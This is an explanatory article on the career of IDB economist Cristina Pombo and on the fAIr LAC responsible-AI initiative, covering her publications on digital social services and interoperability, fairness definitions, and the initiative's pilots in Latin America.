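# Cristina Pombo: career and work on responsible AI at the Inter-American Development Bank

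## Education, career and present post

Cristina Pombo (full name Cristina Pombo Rivera) is a Colombian economist who has spent much of her career at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). She advised the management of its Social Sector department on digital technology and led fAIr LAC, an alliance that the bank began in 2019 with governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. The alliance aims to promote responsible AI in Latin America and the Caribbean, meaning AI that meets a social need and whose risks to people are assessed and reduced, with someone accountable for them. Most public information about Pombo's life comes from short profiles on the websites of the bank and of organizations that worked with her. Few are dated, and they disagree on some points, including whether she has a doctorate.

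The IDB, based in Washington, lends to and advises governments. It dates from 1959 and works in 26 countries of the region. In its annual report for 2025, the IDB calls itself the world's oldest and largest regional development bank. The IDB Group also includes IDB Invest, which works with private companies, and IDB Lab, which finances start-ups and experiments.

The bank's specialist departments each prepare projects and policy advice in their own field. One covers infrastructure and energy, for example, and another covers climate change. Together they have more than 500 specialists, according to IDB's *Vice Presidency for Sectors and Knowledge* page. The Social Sector department works with governments on poverty and on education, employment, social protection and health services, according to IDB's *Social Sector* page.

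Pombo advised the department's manager and the division chiefs who run its separate fields under the manager. OECD.AI's *Cristina Pombo*, a profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), divides the job into "operational issues", which at a development bank means preparing and running projects, and strategies for digital transformation. The strategies covered education, health, social protection, labor markets, gender, diversity and migration, so the job seems to have cut across the divisions. It also took Pombo outside the bank, and in the abstract of a 2021 keynote, Big Data Forum's *The Road To A.I. For Social Good*, she described working with countries in the region to promote the adoption of responsible AI.

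### Education

The profile *Cristina Pombo* from SID-US, the American branch of the Society for International Development, lists a BA in economics from the Universidad del Rosario in Colombia and an MA in applied economics from Johns Hopkins University. It gives no years for either degree. No other profile names both her degrees and the universities that awarded them.

IDB's *Cristina Pombo*, an author profile on one of the bank's blogs, begins "Cristina is a Ph.D. in Economics with an emphasis on social policy". IDB's *Cristina Pombo* page on a second blog has the same text, so it adds no evidence. Neither page gives a university or year for the doctorate.

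The Ph.D. in the blog version may be an editing mistake. *Cristina Pombo Rivera*, a profile published by Big Data Forum, which hosted her at a 2021 conference, has almost the same opening but calls her "an economist with an emphasis on social policy". It places her work at the intersection of technology and "government, ethics & AI", which the blog version cuts to "government ethics & She leads". The blog version is probably later, because it lists an advisory post that the 2021 text lacks, and whoever made that careless cut could also have changed "economist" to "Ph.D." A doctorate finished after 2021 would also explain the difference, but OECD.AI lists the same advisory post and still calls her an economist. No public source seems to settle the matter, and until one does, the BA and the MA are the degrees to rely on.

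By 2021, Pombo had also studied digital transformation in governments at the Harvard Kennedy School and data ethics at the University of Michigan. The Global Entrepreneurship Network (GEN), which supports people starting companies, calls these courses specializations. They are not degrees, and no profile gives the length of either.

### From the coffee federation to external relations

Before joining the bank, Pombo worked for the National Federation of Coffee Growers of Colombia and was an academic adviser in Rosario's economics department. The order and dates of these jobs are unclear. SID-US says she advised the federation's chief executive, while IDB's *Cristina Pombo*, a Spanish profile from a bank blog, says she advised on youth innovation projects. Both could describe the same job if her work for the chief executive included youth projects, though she may have held two posts.

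Pombo worked in three other IDB offices before joining the Social Sector, according to the Spanish profile. She was a specialist in the office for strategic planning and effectiveness, an adviser to the Vice Presidency for Countries, which manages the bank's dealings with its member governments, and an adviser to the management of the Office of External Relations. SID-US lists the planning and country posts before her work on innovation, so External Relations came last of the three. She may have started in planning, judging by that post's lower rank.

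In External Relations, according to GEN, Pombo promoted a "culture of innovation" inside and outside the bank and tried to connect the region's development problems with inventive people elsewhere. That description is vague, but two of her blog posts show what it could mean in practice. *4 lecturas esenciales sobre innovación abierta*, an undated reading list that seems to be the earlier post, introduces open innovation, in which an organization looks for ideas outside and lets others use its own. The term comes from Henry Chesbrough of Berkeley, whose 2003 book leads the list. Another entry, by W. Cohen and D. Levinthal, explains that a company that wants to borrow technology must still do its own research, because otherwise it cannot understand or absorb what others have made. The list also covers the "not invented here" syndrome, the resistance inside organizations to ideas from outside.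 Pombo signed the post as a senior specialist, but according to GEN she was the office's senior advisor. She may have been promoted after writing it.

In the other post, *What can Latin America learn from the Israeli open innovation ecosystem?*, Pombo (2015) drew four lessons from Israel's growth into a center of technology. Pombo was still in External Relations when the post appeared on April 16, 2015, the earliest firm date in the career.

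Her main example was Yozma, a program that the Israeli government launched in 1992, when it needed jobs for nearly a million immigrants, many of them scientists and engineers. The government put $80 million into ten venture funds, which buy stakes in young companies, and required private partners to invest alongside it. It invested another $20 million in start-ups through its own fund. The state took the risk, but private partners could later buy its share at a favorable price and reap the benefits. Israel fully privatized the program in 1998. Pombo wrote that by 2015 the country had more than 5,000 start-ups and its venture funds managed more than $10 billion.

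Her second lesson was to spend more on research and development. Israel spent nearly 4% of its GDP on it, compared with 3.5% in Finland, which ranked next, and an average of 0.8% in Latin America. The third was to build companies for the world market, as Israeli founders had to do in a country of 7.9 million people with almost no trade with its neighbors. Pombo noted that venture funds had financed 65 start-ups that listed on the NASDAQ between 1993 and 2000, compared with four before 1993.

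In the last lesson, about universities, Pombo compared the steps entrepreneurs take in Israel and elsewhere. In some countries, an entrepreneur asks the government for money, then looks for experts, then for an investor. In Israel, the entrepreneur takes the idea to a university, which already has business contacts, and the entrepreneur, university and business go to the government only once they agree on a project. The MAGNET program funded joint research by companies and universities.

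Pombo concluded that government should act as a catalyst, getting public bodies and entrepreneurs to work together rather than trying to build the whole system itself. The post is advocacy for a general reader, and its evidence is thin for so broad a claim. Pombo did not look at countries where similar policies achieved less. Pombo presents the immigrants as people who needed jobs, but they were also a huge supply of trained engineers, which no Latin American government could have arranged by copying Yozma. By Pombo's own account, geography largely forced Israeli companies to turn to foreign markets, so that turn doesn't fit well in a list of decisions. A note at the end of the post does acknowledge that reproducing the Israeli formula is "anything but simple".

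Nothing in it concerns AI. The author profile underneath mentions fAIr LAC, but the bank must have added that at least four years later. Still, fAIr LAC also rests on the idea that a public institution can do most by bringing companies, universities and governments together, and Pombo held that idea well before the alliance existed.

### Adviser in the Social Sector

Pombo moved to the Social Sector after April 2015, probably by 2018, when her publications on digital social services begin. The subjects of her posts on the bank's open knowledge blog also changed. In the IDB's list of them, the Israel post is followed by pieces on automating a social service with AI, who owns personal data, and the risks of AI.

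Marcelo Cabrol, with whom Pombo later wrote fAIr LAC's founding document, took over as the department's manager in August 2017, according to Concordia's *Marcelo Cabrol*. Ferdinando Regalía has held the post since October 16, 2021, according to IDB's *Ferdinando Regalía* page. Pombo was still a principal adviser in 2023, so she seems to have kept her position after the change of manager.

Her title varies by source. The IDB's Spanish profile describes her as adviser to the manager on the digital economy strategy, a plan to use digital technology to make social services more efficient. That description is probably the oldest, since it does not mention AI or fAIr LAC. In 2021 the Big Data Forum introduced her as "Principal Advisor, Head of Digital and Data Cluster". OECD.AI lists her as "Principal Advisor and Digital Lead". *La IA puede ofrecer muchos beneficios en salud y educación* (2023),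 an interview on the website Gadgerss, calls her only "Asesora Principal" (principal adviser).

It is unclear how much her work changed with her titles. The 2021 and OECD.AI profiles describe her duties in the same words, so "digital lead" may just be a new name for the head of the cluster. There is no public information on how many people worked in the cluster or whether it had a budget. GEN adds that her job had a special focus on reducing gender bias in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data.

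### Outside roles

By 2021 Pombo belonged to the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, whose members come from government, business, universities and civil society and advise the organization on AI policy. An OECD site published her article about the IDB's plans for responsible AI in the region in June 2020.

Later profiles also place Pombo on the advisory board of the "Artificial Intelligence Experiential Institute" at Northeastern University in Boston. This is most likely the AI Ethics Advisory Board of the university's Institute for Experiential AI, as no institute has quite the name given in the profiles. Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy* (2022) reported the board's launch that August, with more than 40 members from universities, companies and other organizations. The timing fits, because her 2021 profile lists no Northeastern role.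 But the university's own announcement, *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*, does not include her name, so the match remains an inference.

The board works as an outside consultant. When a company brings it an ethical question about an AI system, the board forms a small committee of members who know the subject to work out an answer. Its co-chair Cansu Canca, a specialist in AI ethics, stressed that the board does not review projects or check compliance. It is unknown how many cases, if any, Pombo took part in.

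### Present post

The most recent dated source that gives Pombo's title is the Gadgerss interview of April 13, 2023. The OECD.AI and GEN profiles describe her as principal advisor in the present tense, but neither is dated. The 2026 copyright line on GEN's page applies to the whole website, so it does not show how old the profile is.

In October 2024, after that interview, the bank's president, Ilan Goldfajn, announced an immediate reorganization to replace a 17-year-old structure, the Jamaica Gleaner (2024) reported. The Social Sector gained a division for labor markets and social protection. The bank also created a vice presidency for human resources and digital transformation, whose digital work covers the technology the bank itself uses. The IDB announced only the highlights and did not mention the digital and data cluster, so it is unclear what happened to the cluster.

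Pombo's name appears once more, in the January 2025 *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group* (Vargas, Muente Kunigami and colleagues, 2025), the group's AI strategy. The document lists her, without a title or department, in the team from across the group that prepared it. This is weaker evidence for 2025 than the date suggests, because a footnote cites a web page that the team checked on September 15, 2024. At least part of the work therefore came before the reorganization, and Pombo's part may have been over by then.

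Later dated records of Pombo's employment are hard to find, so as of December 2026 it is uncertain whether she is still the Social Sector's principal adviser, has another post at the bank or has left.

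## Publications on digital social services, 2018 and 2019

Before fAIr LAC began, Pombo co-wrote two works on how governments could use digital technology in health, education and other social services. The first, from May 2018, surveys new technologies and their possible uses. The second, from 2019, addresses the narrower, more practical problem of getting different ministries' computer systems to exchange data and use it (interoperability).

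### Social Services for Digital Citizens

In *Social Services for Digital Citizens* (2018), Pombo, Gupta and Stankovich argued that new technologies could help governments in Latin America and the Caribbean provide better social services at lower cost. Ravi Gupta was co-founder and chief executive of Tambourine Innovation Ventures and specialized in bringing inventions to market. Miriam Stankovich, listed as Mirjana Stankovic in the Spanish edition, was a lawyer and economist who had consulted for the World Bank and the European Commission. The monograph does not identify who wrote which part, and a notice at the end states that the opinions in it are not necessarily the bank's.

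In the Spanish edition, *Servicios sociales para ciudadanos digitales* (2018), Pombo, Gupta and Stankovic started their argument from the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label for the current wave of digital, physical and biological technologies. They described it as faster and broader than earlier revolutions, which changed single products rather than whole systems. They expected losers as well as winners. About 300 million people in the region had no internet access, and they thought that success might depend less on technology policy than on how governments shared out the gains.

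Most of the technologies they examined depend on one another. The internet of things, meaning everyday objects and sensors with an internet connection, produces data. Cloud computing stores and processes the data on remote servers. Big data analysis looks for patterns in the resulting large datasets, and AI uses those patterns to make recommendations or decisions. A hospital could track patients' vital signs through sensors and support small rural clinics by video. Virtual reality puts the user inside a simulated place, while augmented reality lays information over a real one. Both appear mostly as teaching aids and as ways to show citizens a planned road or park.

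The authors had high hopes for blockchain, a record that many computers hold in identical copies. Each block of entries carries a code that stops matching if someone alters the contents. They imagined that a farmer in Haiti whose paper land title burned or vanished with the municipal buildings in the 2010 earthquake could have used a blockchain to prove ownership. They admitted that many poor people lacked the phone or connection to use one. A blockchain also protects false entries from later changes, so it would not help a farmer whose neighbor had wrongly registered the land first.

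The uses they saw for AI were more practical. Chatbots could answer routine questions and leave harder cases to staff. Software was already helping doctors read X-rays and detect skin cancers, and an experiment in Uganda had shown that Android phones could diagnose malaria, which normally requires a trained person with a microscope.

The most useful pages for an official are those on what an agency should check before it automates a decision. Pombo and colleagues set five conditions:

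1. The agency must know whether its problem calls for a prediction or for an understanding of causes. Software might predict which pupils will drop out, for example, without showing whether a grant would keep them in school.
2. It must find out what data exist. Government data are often scattered and in different formats.
3. It needs enough examples to train the software, and they must represent the whole population. This is hard where many people are offline.
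4. The data must be of good quality, because the tool's decisions can be no better.
5. The agency must protect the tool from hackers and design its data systems for privacy and against bias.

They also asked who is responsible when a chatbot learns harmful behavior from its users, since developers cannot foresee everything it will learn and the technology changes faster than the law. As an example of algorithmic bias, in which a system treats some groups unfairly, they cited a search function on the job site LinkedIn. Its early users were mostly men, and it ended up showing women fewer of the better-paid jobs.

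The monograph, though, sometimes makes enthusiastic claims that its own warnings, including the first of its five conditions, should have tempered. A few pages after listing those conditions, it says that big data analysis promises an impartial, ideology-free evaluation of public services, which is hard to reconcile with the LinkedIn case. It also forecasts that the technologies around us will be able to detect our emotions by 2023, citing sources that include a speakers' agency page and an article by Rana el Kaliouby, co-founder of a company that sold emotion-recognition software. Elsewhere it credits a Peruvian app that showed voters their nearest polling station with a fall of almost 60% in abstention between the presidential elections of 2011 and 2016. That is a huge effect for such a simple tool, and the monograph offers no comparison that could rule out other causes.

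#### The case of Plan Ceibal

The longest case is Plan Ceibal, Uruguay's program to address unequal access to computers by bringing them into schools. According to Pombo and colleagues, 43% of primary schools had no computer before the program, and those that had one were probably private schools for well-off families. Public schools in low-income areas had one computer for every 78 students.

Uruguay responded by becoming one of the first countries to give every primary school child a laptop. The plan included internet access, which also helped with a shortage of English teachers by allowing expert teachers to appear in classrooms by video. Almost 80,000 children were learning English this way by the time of the monograph.

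These figures show that the program reached many children, but not how much English they learned or whether the gap in results between rich and poor pupils narrowed, although the paper presents Plan Ceibal as a program for social equity more than for education alone. Plan Ceibal is still a sensible case study because the technology is ordinary and the service problem came first.

#### Recommendations

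The authors wanted governments to replace policies from the analog age, train officials in digital skills and coordinate privacy protection nationally. They favored experiments through public innovation laboratories, such as the one Mexico City set up in 2013. They also called for wider internet access and for closing the gender gap in technology use.

Their most specific proposals concern social protection. They want health cover and pensions to follow workers from job to job, and governments to spend more on helping the unemployed find work. Their model is Denmark, which spent 1.5% of its GDP on such help and combined it with loose rules on hiring and firing. The estimates they quote for job losses by 2030 range from two million to two billion, and their case for these reforms does not depend on a firm forecast.

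The monograph includes no costs or order of priority, so a minister who agreed with all of it would still have to decide what to do first.

### The ABC of Social Services Interoperability

To work on the scattered data, the bank approved $350,000 on August 20, 2018, three months after the monograph appeared, for a regional project called *Interoperability of Public Platforms to Provide more Efficient and Better Social Services*. The project led to *El ABC de la interoperabilidad de los servicios sociales* (2019), which Pombo wrote with G. Ortega, F. Olmedo, M. Solalinde and A. Cubo. It includes a guide for governments and a companion volume with a conceptual and methodological framework. A footnote in the companion identifies that volume as the final product of a consultancy by the firm SERINCO, so Pombo's share of its text is uncertain.

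The IDB produced *The ABC of Social Services Interoperability* because, according to the bank's summary of the guide, governments in the region spend about 10% of GDP on social services but find it difficult to know whether each citizen receives them on time and at a decent quality.

The IDB framework distinguishes interoperability from integration. A ministry integrates data when it uses identity numbers to match a list of enrolled pupils against a list of vaccinated children. Systems interoperate when an event in one triggers the right action in another. For instance, when a hospital records a birth, the social security system grants the mother's leave and the civil registry registers the child, without anyone filling in a second form.

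#### How a benefits office would check a school record

One of the framework's examples is a conditional cash transfer, a benefit for poor families who must keep their children in school or get them vaccinated. Without a data link between the education ministry and the benefits office, a parent has to take a certificate from the school to the benefits office. The framework's method for replacing that certificate starts by assessing how ready the two institutions are to exchange data, using a "maturity model", a scale for rating systems and procedures.

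The next step depends on whether the country has a national exchange system. If it has one that works well, the two bodies can use it. If the system is still being built, they may have to strengthen their own systems first. If there is none, the social ministries can build a smaller network, as long as it can join a national one later.

They must then choose a route for the data, and the framework compares three:

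- **Bilateral.** The education ministry sends its enrollment file to the benefits office, and further copies to any other body that needs one. This is quick to start, but the copies soon disagree.
- **Central.** Every ministry sends its data to one large database, which the benefits office consults. Duplicates remain a risk, and the office cannot correct an error in the ministry's original record.
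- **Federated.** Each ministry keeps its own data. A coordinating body passes on the office's question and the ministry's answer, and logs the exchange without storing the records. The framework describes this as the most widely accepted model.

In the federated version, the office would ask the education ministry whether the child with a given identity number is in school, and the ministry would answer from its register. The two would need several kinds of agreements to do this.

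The legal issues come from the rules on personal data and from the need to give an electronic answer the same force as a stamped certificate, which may require a country to change its laws on electronic signatures or digital identity. The framework also requires clear and conscious consent for the use of sensitive data. Consent is a weak protection here, because a family that depends on the payment can hardly refuse.

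On the organizational side, the parties must agree on which officials may see which records and for what purpose, who pays, and how long the service may be down before someone has to step in. Staff whose work changes will need training. The IDB framework strongly emphasizes leadership because governments rarely have a standing structure for work across ministries, and neither ministry can give the other orders.

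The technical agreements cover the format of the messages, security and the meaning of the data, which is easy to overlook. For example, a child who registered in March and stopped attending in May is still "enrolled" in one sense, but may not meet the condition for the benefit. The system must also verify the identity of the official or program requesting data, and record each request so that citizens can find out how the state used their data.

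Once the answer arrives as data rather than a scanned certificate, a computer can apply the benefit's rules automatically. In the framework's example, a $100 grant rises by half for an unemployed person. The computer would read the employment record, calculate $150 and release the money. Citizens who lack internet access or a digital identity, or who cannot read, must still be able to get the service through an office or a helper.

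#### Risks of connected records

Many of the framework's examples involve detecting improper payments, such as pensions paid to the dead and transfers that women still receive after their circumstances have improved. Detecting these could save money, but a connected system also spreads mistakes. If a school is late in updating its register, an automatic rule could stop payments to a family that has met every requirement. The framework acknowledges that interoperability can lead to discrimination and misuse of sensitive information. Its ideal is a recognized national committee or working group that reviews data ethics problems and updates the rules.

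The emphasis on institutions was well placed. CEPAL (2021), the United Nations economic commission for the region, later found that countries had focused mainly on technology, without fully understanding what public institutions needed and without making citizens the priority.

### What carried over into fAIr LAC

The clearest link to fAIr LAC is that its founding document, the 2020 technical note, cites the 2019 guide when arguing that AI needs complete, connected and lawfully used data. fAIr LAC's website also offers the framework volume, *El ABC de la interoperabilidad de los servicios sociales*, among its resources.

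The framework already included an example close to AI, a statistical model that uses data on health services, school dropout and gender to find areas at risk of unwanted teenage pregnancy, so that the state can direct education and prevention there. No single ministry holds all of that data, and much of it is very sensitive. A government that wanted such a model would face the same questions about consent and access as the benefits office, with more at stake.

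Other concerns in the 2018 monograph reappear in fAIr LAC's idea of responsible AI. The advice to understand the problem before choosing a tool resembles fAIr LAC's requirement that a social need justify the use of AI, and the concern about who is responsible when a chatbot misbehaves became a requirement for accountability. These similarities are weaker evidence of a link than the citation is, because fAIr LAC also followed the OECD AI Principles, which include accountability.

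Pombo kept writing about interoperability after the alliance began. The blog post *5 beneficios de la interoperabilidad para una gestión migratoria exitosa* (Pombo, 2023), on migration services, presents it as a way to give policymakers current figures on migrants and their needs.

### The 2018 expectations in 2026

The monograph's point about scattered government data remains relevant. In late 2025 the Alianza del Pacífico (2025), a bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, was still promoting interoperability to its members as a key tool for fair access to social services. In June 2026 the IDB published a new framework for school data alone. In *Conceptual Framework for Interoperability in Educational Information Systems*, Eusebio, Pérez Alfaro and Vinacur (2026) divide the task into legal, organizational, technical and semantic work and insist on balance among the four. Marcelo Pérez Alfaro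 had also helped with the 2019 guide. The bank saw a need for another framework seven years later, which suggests that ministries have found the advice hard to carry out.

Some countries do have working connections. *Experiencias de interoperabilidad en servicios de gobierno digital en Iberoamérica* (2026), published by SEGIB, the secretariat of the Ibero-American countries, covers exchange platforms in Colombia, Argentina and Spain. But Colombia was already among the region's leaders in 2019, so its platform is weak evidence about progress elsewhere.

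Colombia's platform uses X-Road, software from Estonia that lets agencies query one another's databases over secure connections while each stays in charge of its own records. X-Road is not a blockchain, so Colombia found a way to link public records without the technology that the monograph presented as highly promising.

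## fAIr LAC: how it began, who built it and how it works

fAIr LAC began with a small budget. On April 24, 2019, the IDB approved $530,000 to develop its own skills in the ethical use of AI for social services, starting with the Social Sector department, according to Early Warning System's *Fair LAC*, an entry in a public database of development bank projects. Vargas and colleagues also date the launch to April 2019, while IDB Lab places it late that year. Both could be right if the bank started work in the spring and presented the alliance publicly once it had partners.

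### Leadership and collaborators

There seems to be no public account of the bank appointing Pombo to lead the initiative. Big Data Forum wrote in 2021 that she "spearheads" it as adviser to the department's management, so the role probably came with her existing job.

fAIr LAC's founding document, a 2020 technical note, lists its four authors in a different order in Spanish and English. The Spanish version, *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, lists them alphabetically, starting with Cabrol and González. The English version, *fAIr LAC* (2020), puts Pombo first and the other three in alphabetical order, starting with Cabrol. This kind of order usually means that the first author did the most work or led the project.

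Pombo's link with Marcelo Cabrol may also have mattered. Cabrol joined the bank in 1998 as a project specialist and ran its Education Division from 2007 to 2012, according to Concordia. He then managed External Relations, where Pombo also worked. There he led the creation of Demand Solutions, a program that applied entrepreneurs' methods to problems such as public health and transport. Both later moved to the Social Sector, Cabrol in 2017 and Pombo probably by 2018. He may well have brought her with him, but this is an inference from the dates.

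The note's other two authors were Natalia González Alarcón, who later co-wrote an IDB study of how organizations can share data, and Roberto Sánchez Ávalos. The bank designed fAIr LAC with the consultancy C Minds and took advice from a 16-person consultative group. Its members included Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who studies bias on the web; Gemma Galdon Clavell, who founded a firm that audits algorithms; and Joana Varón, founder of the Brazilian digital rights group Coding Rights. The note thanks them all together, so we can't tell what each of them changed.

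Technology companies also took part. *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the network's backgrounds as ranging "from big tech to philosophy". The telecommunications company Telefónica announced in a post by Dutra-Borges de Almeida, *Telefónica joins the fAIr LAC initiative to promote the ethical use*, that it had joined. Such companies know how the systems work, but their participation also meant that the industry would help write its own guidance.

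### The 2020 technical note

The four authors used the OECD's definition of AI, a computer system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. They focused more on how AI is used than on the technique, because a prediction can change someone's life whether software acts on it directly or an official treats it as advice. Most of the risks they discussed come from machine learning.

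They also took the OECD AI Principles as their guide. There are five:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet, and help to reduce inequality.
2. It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
3. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and be able to understand and challenge a result that harms them.
4. Systems should be robust and secure throughout their life, including when someone misuses them.
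5. The people and organizations that build and run a system should answer for it.

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, a month after the bank approved the first funding for fAIr LAC, so the initiative did not originate with the principles. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru had signed up to them by the time of the note, but Cabrol and colleagues found that countries had barely begun to apply them. They therefore focused on the difficulties of applying the principles, which they sorted into eight groups after discussions with specialists in the region.

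| Group of challenges | What can go wrong | Example in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Digital transformation and skills | Data are scattered or missing, and too few people can work with AI | Poor rural areas with little or no data |
| Understanding and policy design | A project starts from the technology instead of the social problem | A working system paired with the wrong policy |
| Infrastructure and security | Data leak, or attackers fool the system | A file on about 94 million Mexican voters, left online without a password in 2016 |
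| Data | Records contain past discrimination, or too few examples of some groups | An Amazon hiring tool that learned from ten years of decisions and favored men |
| Technical development | Developers train or test the model badly, or keep using it after the world has changed | A model tested on the data it learned from, like a student who has seen the answers |
| Use | Results are unfair to a group, or affect it more heavily | Scores for the risk of reoffending that deepen a group's exclusion |
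| Accountability | Nobody clearly answers for the harm | A patient who dies waiting after an algorithm set the order of treatment |
| Effects on society | Staff use the tool poorly, jobs change, or a few organizations control the data | Officials who ignore a tool's recommendations |

The paper distinguishes a biased result from an unequal effect. Algorithmic bias is a systematic error that can come from the data or from training, and it does harm once someone bases a decision on it. An unequal effect can occur without such an error. For example, a benefits system might assess every application correctly but accept applications only online, which would shut out families without internet access. An audit of the model alone would miss that problem.

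They describe interpretability as the ability to trace cause and effect in a model, and explainability as the ability to understand in human terms how it works. They then make the doubtful claim, without giving evidence, that one generally falls as the other rises. The more familiar trade-off, itself disputed, is between a model's accuracy and how easily people can understand it.

#### Should anyone build the system at all?

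The authors want governments to check that AI is necessary and proportionate before they build anything. They were responding to what the writer Evgeny Morozov calls "technological solutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems by itself. The check covers the risk to people's rights, how many people the system could affect and how vulnerable those people are. It may show that AI would contribute little or would be the wrong tool.

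For fAIr LAC's own pilots, specialists from the Social Sector and outside experts from the network were to make this assessment, considering the policy that would follow from the system's results. The test is sensible but loose, because the note sets no level of risk at which a project must stop and gives nobody explicit power to stop one. The bank would also be helping to judge projects it wanted to run.

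#### Two meanings of a fair scholarship

Even a justified system needs a definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions can conflict. Under **demographic parity**, each group receives the good result at the same rate. Under **equality of opportunity**, people with the same qualifications have the same chance of it, whatever their group. The note uses scholarships as an example but gives no numbers, so suppose that two groups of 100 students apply for 60 scholarships. Group A has 60 qualified applicants, group B has 30, and only qualified applicants can win.

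Demographic parity is based on all 200 applicants. There are enough scholarships for 30% of them, so each group gets 30. Equality of opportunity is based on the 90 who qualify. There are enough scholarships for two-thirds of them, so group A gets 40 and group B gets 20.

| Rule | Scholarships, A and B | Share of all applicants who win, A and B | Share of qualified applicants who win, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
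| Demographic parity | 30 and 30 | 30% and 30% | 50% and 100% |
| Equality of opportunity | 40 and 20 | 40% and 20% | 67% and 67% |

With these numbers, the program can't award all 60 scholarships and satisfy both rules. Under the first rule, a qualified student in group A is half as likely to get a scholarship as an equally qualified student in group B. Under the second, group B gets only a third of the scholarships, and if its members did worse because they went to poorer schools, the program passes that disadvantage on.

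Cabrol and colleagues left the choice between the rules open, arguing that ideas of justice differ between cultures and that a society may decide to favor a group for a time to make up for past discrimination. They planned to study the question in each pilot. They also listed **counterfactual fairness**, under which a result must stay the same if only the applicant's gender or race changes. They warned against simply removing such attributes from the data, because that makes it impossible to evaluate the result. So software cannot pass a general test for fairness until someone with the authority to decide has defined fairness for that program.

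### From guides to law

The note sets out three lines of work. The first is a diverse network, which includes the consultative group and a public observatory of AI projects in social services, including projects the bank did not fund. The second is building capacity for responsible adoption through pilots, training and incentives such as recognition and easier access to funding. The third is quality and risk reduction, which includes the plan for moving from voluntary guidance to binding rules.

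For example, a company that sells job-matching software to a public employment office would first have guides to help its developers check their data and test whether women receive worse recommendations. It would then assess its own product, identify the main risks and decide how to reduce them. Next, an independent body would set a standard through technical committees, and an outside certifier would check whether the company meets it. A certificate could help the company win customers. Finally, a government could turn good practice into law, with clear penalties. It could first try out rules in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for testing new technology.

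The authors adapted this plan from a model by Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida, in which work on the different layers of governance can happen at the same time. But they saw self-regulation as a key first step and law as a long-term aim, because industry moves faster than governments and voluntary rules are easier to test and change. They admitted that a company's incentives may conflict with the general welfare, so they also wanted standards and official rules.

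The bank's later experience supports that caution. Vargas and colleagues reported that few companies in the region had built ethics into their work on AI, and that developers struggled to reconcile fairness and accountability with profit.

fAIr LAC produced guidance on auditing algorithms and managing data, and a self-assessment tool called fAIr LAC 3S. IDB Lab has approved a project to support certification. Legislation is further behind. According to the same 2025 framework, 17 of the bank's 26 borrowing countries had passed personal data laws, and only five of those laws specifically addressed automated decisions.

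### Hubs and pilots

fAIr LAC works in individual countries through hubs, which bring together local governments, companies and universities. The note lists three as of December 2019: the Mexican state of Jalisco, Uruguay and Costa Rica. However, CINDE, Costa Rica's investment promotion agency, called the Costa Rican hub the fourth when it launched, after Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay. The bank had probably agreed on the Costa Rican hub by 2019 but opened it later.

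#### Jalisco

The Jalisco hub was a much larger project than the bank's initial one. Tec de Monterrey, the private university that hosted the hub, announced a three-year, $2.45 million plan in *Con Inteligencia Artificial*. The university contributed $1 million of that in researchers' time, laboratories and software. Its partners were the IDB, the state government and C Minds.

More than 40 researchers were to work on four problems that the state had chosen. In health, they would build predictive models to find vulnerable people early enough for preventive care. In education, they would study why students drop out of school. The other two problems were traffic and the conditions that draw young people into violence.

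The violence project shows why the necessity test matters. Research on neighborhoods could help the state decide where to put a youth center. A model that scored individual teenagers would be far riskier, because it could draw police attention to teenagers who had done nothing wrong. The university's one-line description could fit either kind of project. IDB's *fAIr LAC Jalisco*, which seems to be a later page, lists the environment and digital government alongside health and education but no longer mentions traffic or violence, and it is unclear why.

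The partners presented their results at a forum in 2023. By then the hub's program for AI start-ups had supported 24 companies, according to Tec de Monterrey's *Apoyo a startups, clave para la inteligencia artificial*. Ernesto Stein, the IDB Group's representative in Mexico, said that the hub had introduced more than 300 officials to AI and its responsible use. Enrique Cortés, who directed the university's AI center, recalled that Mexico had very few well-funded AI start-ups in 2020.

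These figures come from the partners themselves and measure activity, not whether patients received care earlier or fewer pupils left school. Some of the start-ups might have appeared without the hub, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off an AI boom, as Cortés himself pointed out.

#### Costa Rica and the wider pilots

The Costa Rican hub put more emphasis on discussion and policy. CINDE convened an advisory council that met monthly and included the education and science ministries, the social security institution, Intel and Microsoft, according to IDB's *fAIr LAC Costa Rica*. One product was a paper on why the country needed a policy framework for responsible AI.

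*Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean*, by Carrasco, Narita and colleagues, reports six lessons that IDB Lab drew from pilots in Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. The most practical is to get a commitment from both an organization's leaders and its technical staff, which makes them more likely to carry out a pilot and monitor it. The paper also reports that people understood "responsible AI" in different ways, so projects needed open discussion in simple language.

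Growing beyond a pilot was harder still. Vargas and colleagues wrote that the organizations meant to use the systems often could not integrate or maintain them, and that efforts to include excluded communities had raised concerns about surveillance and the mass collection of online data. In April 2023, the bank approved another $150,000 for pilots in social services, according to IDB's *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative*. That is a small sum for work in several countries and would not have paid for much long-term maintenance.

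### fAIr LAC+ and the move beyond social services

The bank expanded the initiative into fAIr LAC+ in November 2023, as Jamaica Observer's *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC* (2023) reported. The new phase offered governments and companies advice on regulation, technology and skills in one place. IDB (2023) also promised a network of research centers and support for testing regulations before countries adopted them. The bank presented the plan at a meeting of the region's e-government leaders, which suggests that its focus had widened beyond social services.

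The IDB Group's AI framework of January 2025 made fAIr LAC+ the mechanism for coordinating AI work across the whole group, where a first count had found more than 80 projects. The mechanism's tasks include leading talks between governments, giving technical support and helping departments work together. Fernando Vargas and Arturo Muente Kunigami led the work on the framework, and Pombo and Cabrol were among the contributors. Muente had already commented on the 2020 note.

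The emphasis also changed. The 2020 paper advised governments to ask first whether a problem needed AI. The framework still covers bias, privacy and accountability, but it calls rapid and responsible adoption urgent and presents AI as a way for the region to catch up economically. Its strategy has three pillars: institutions and governance, data and infrastructure, and people.

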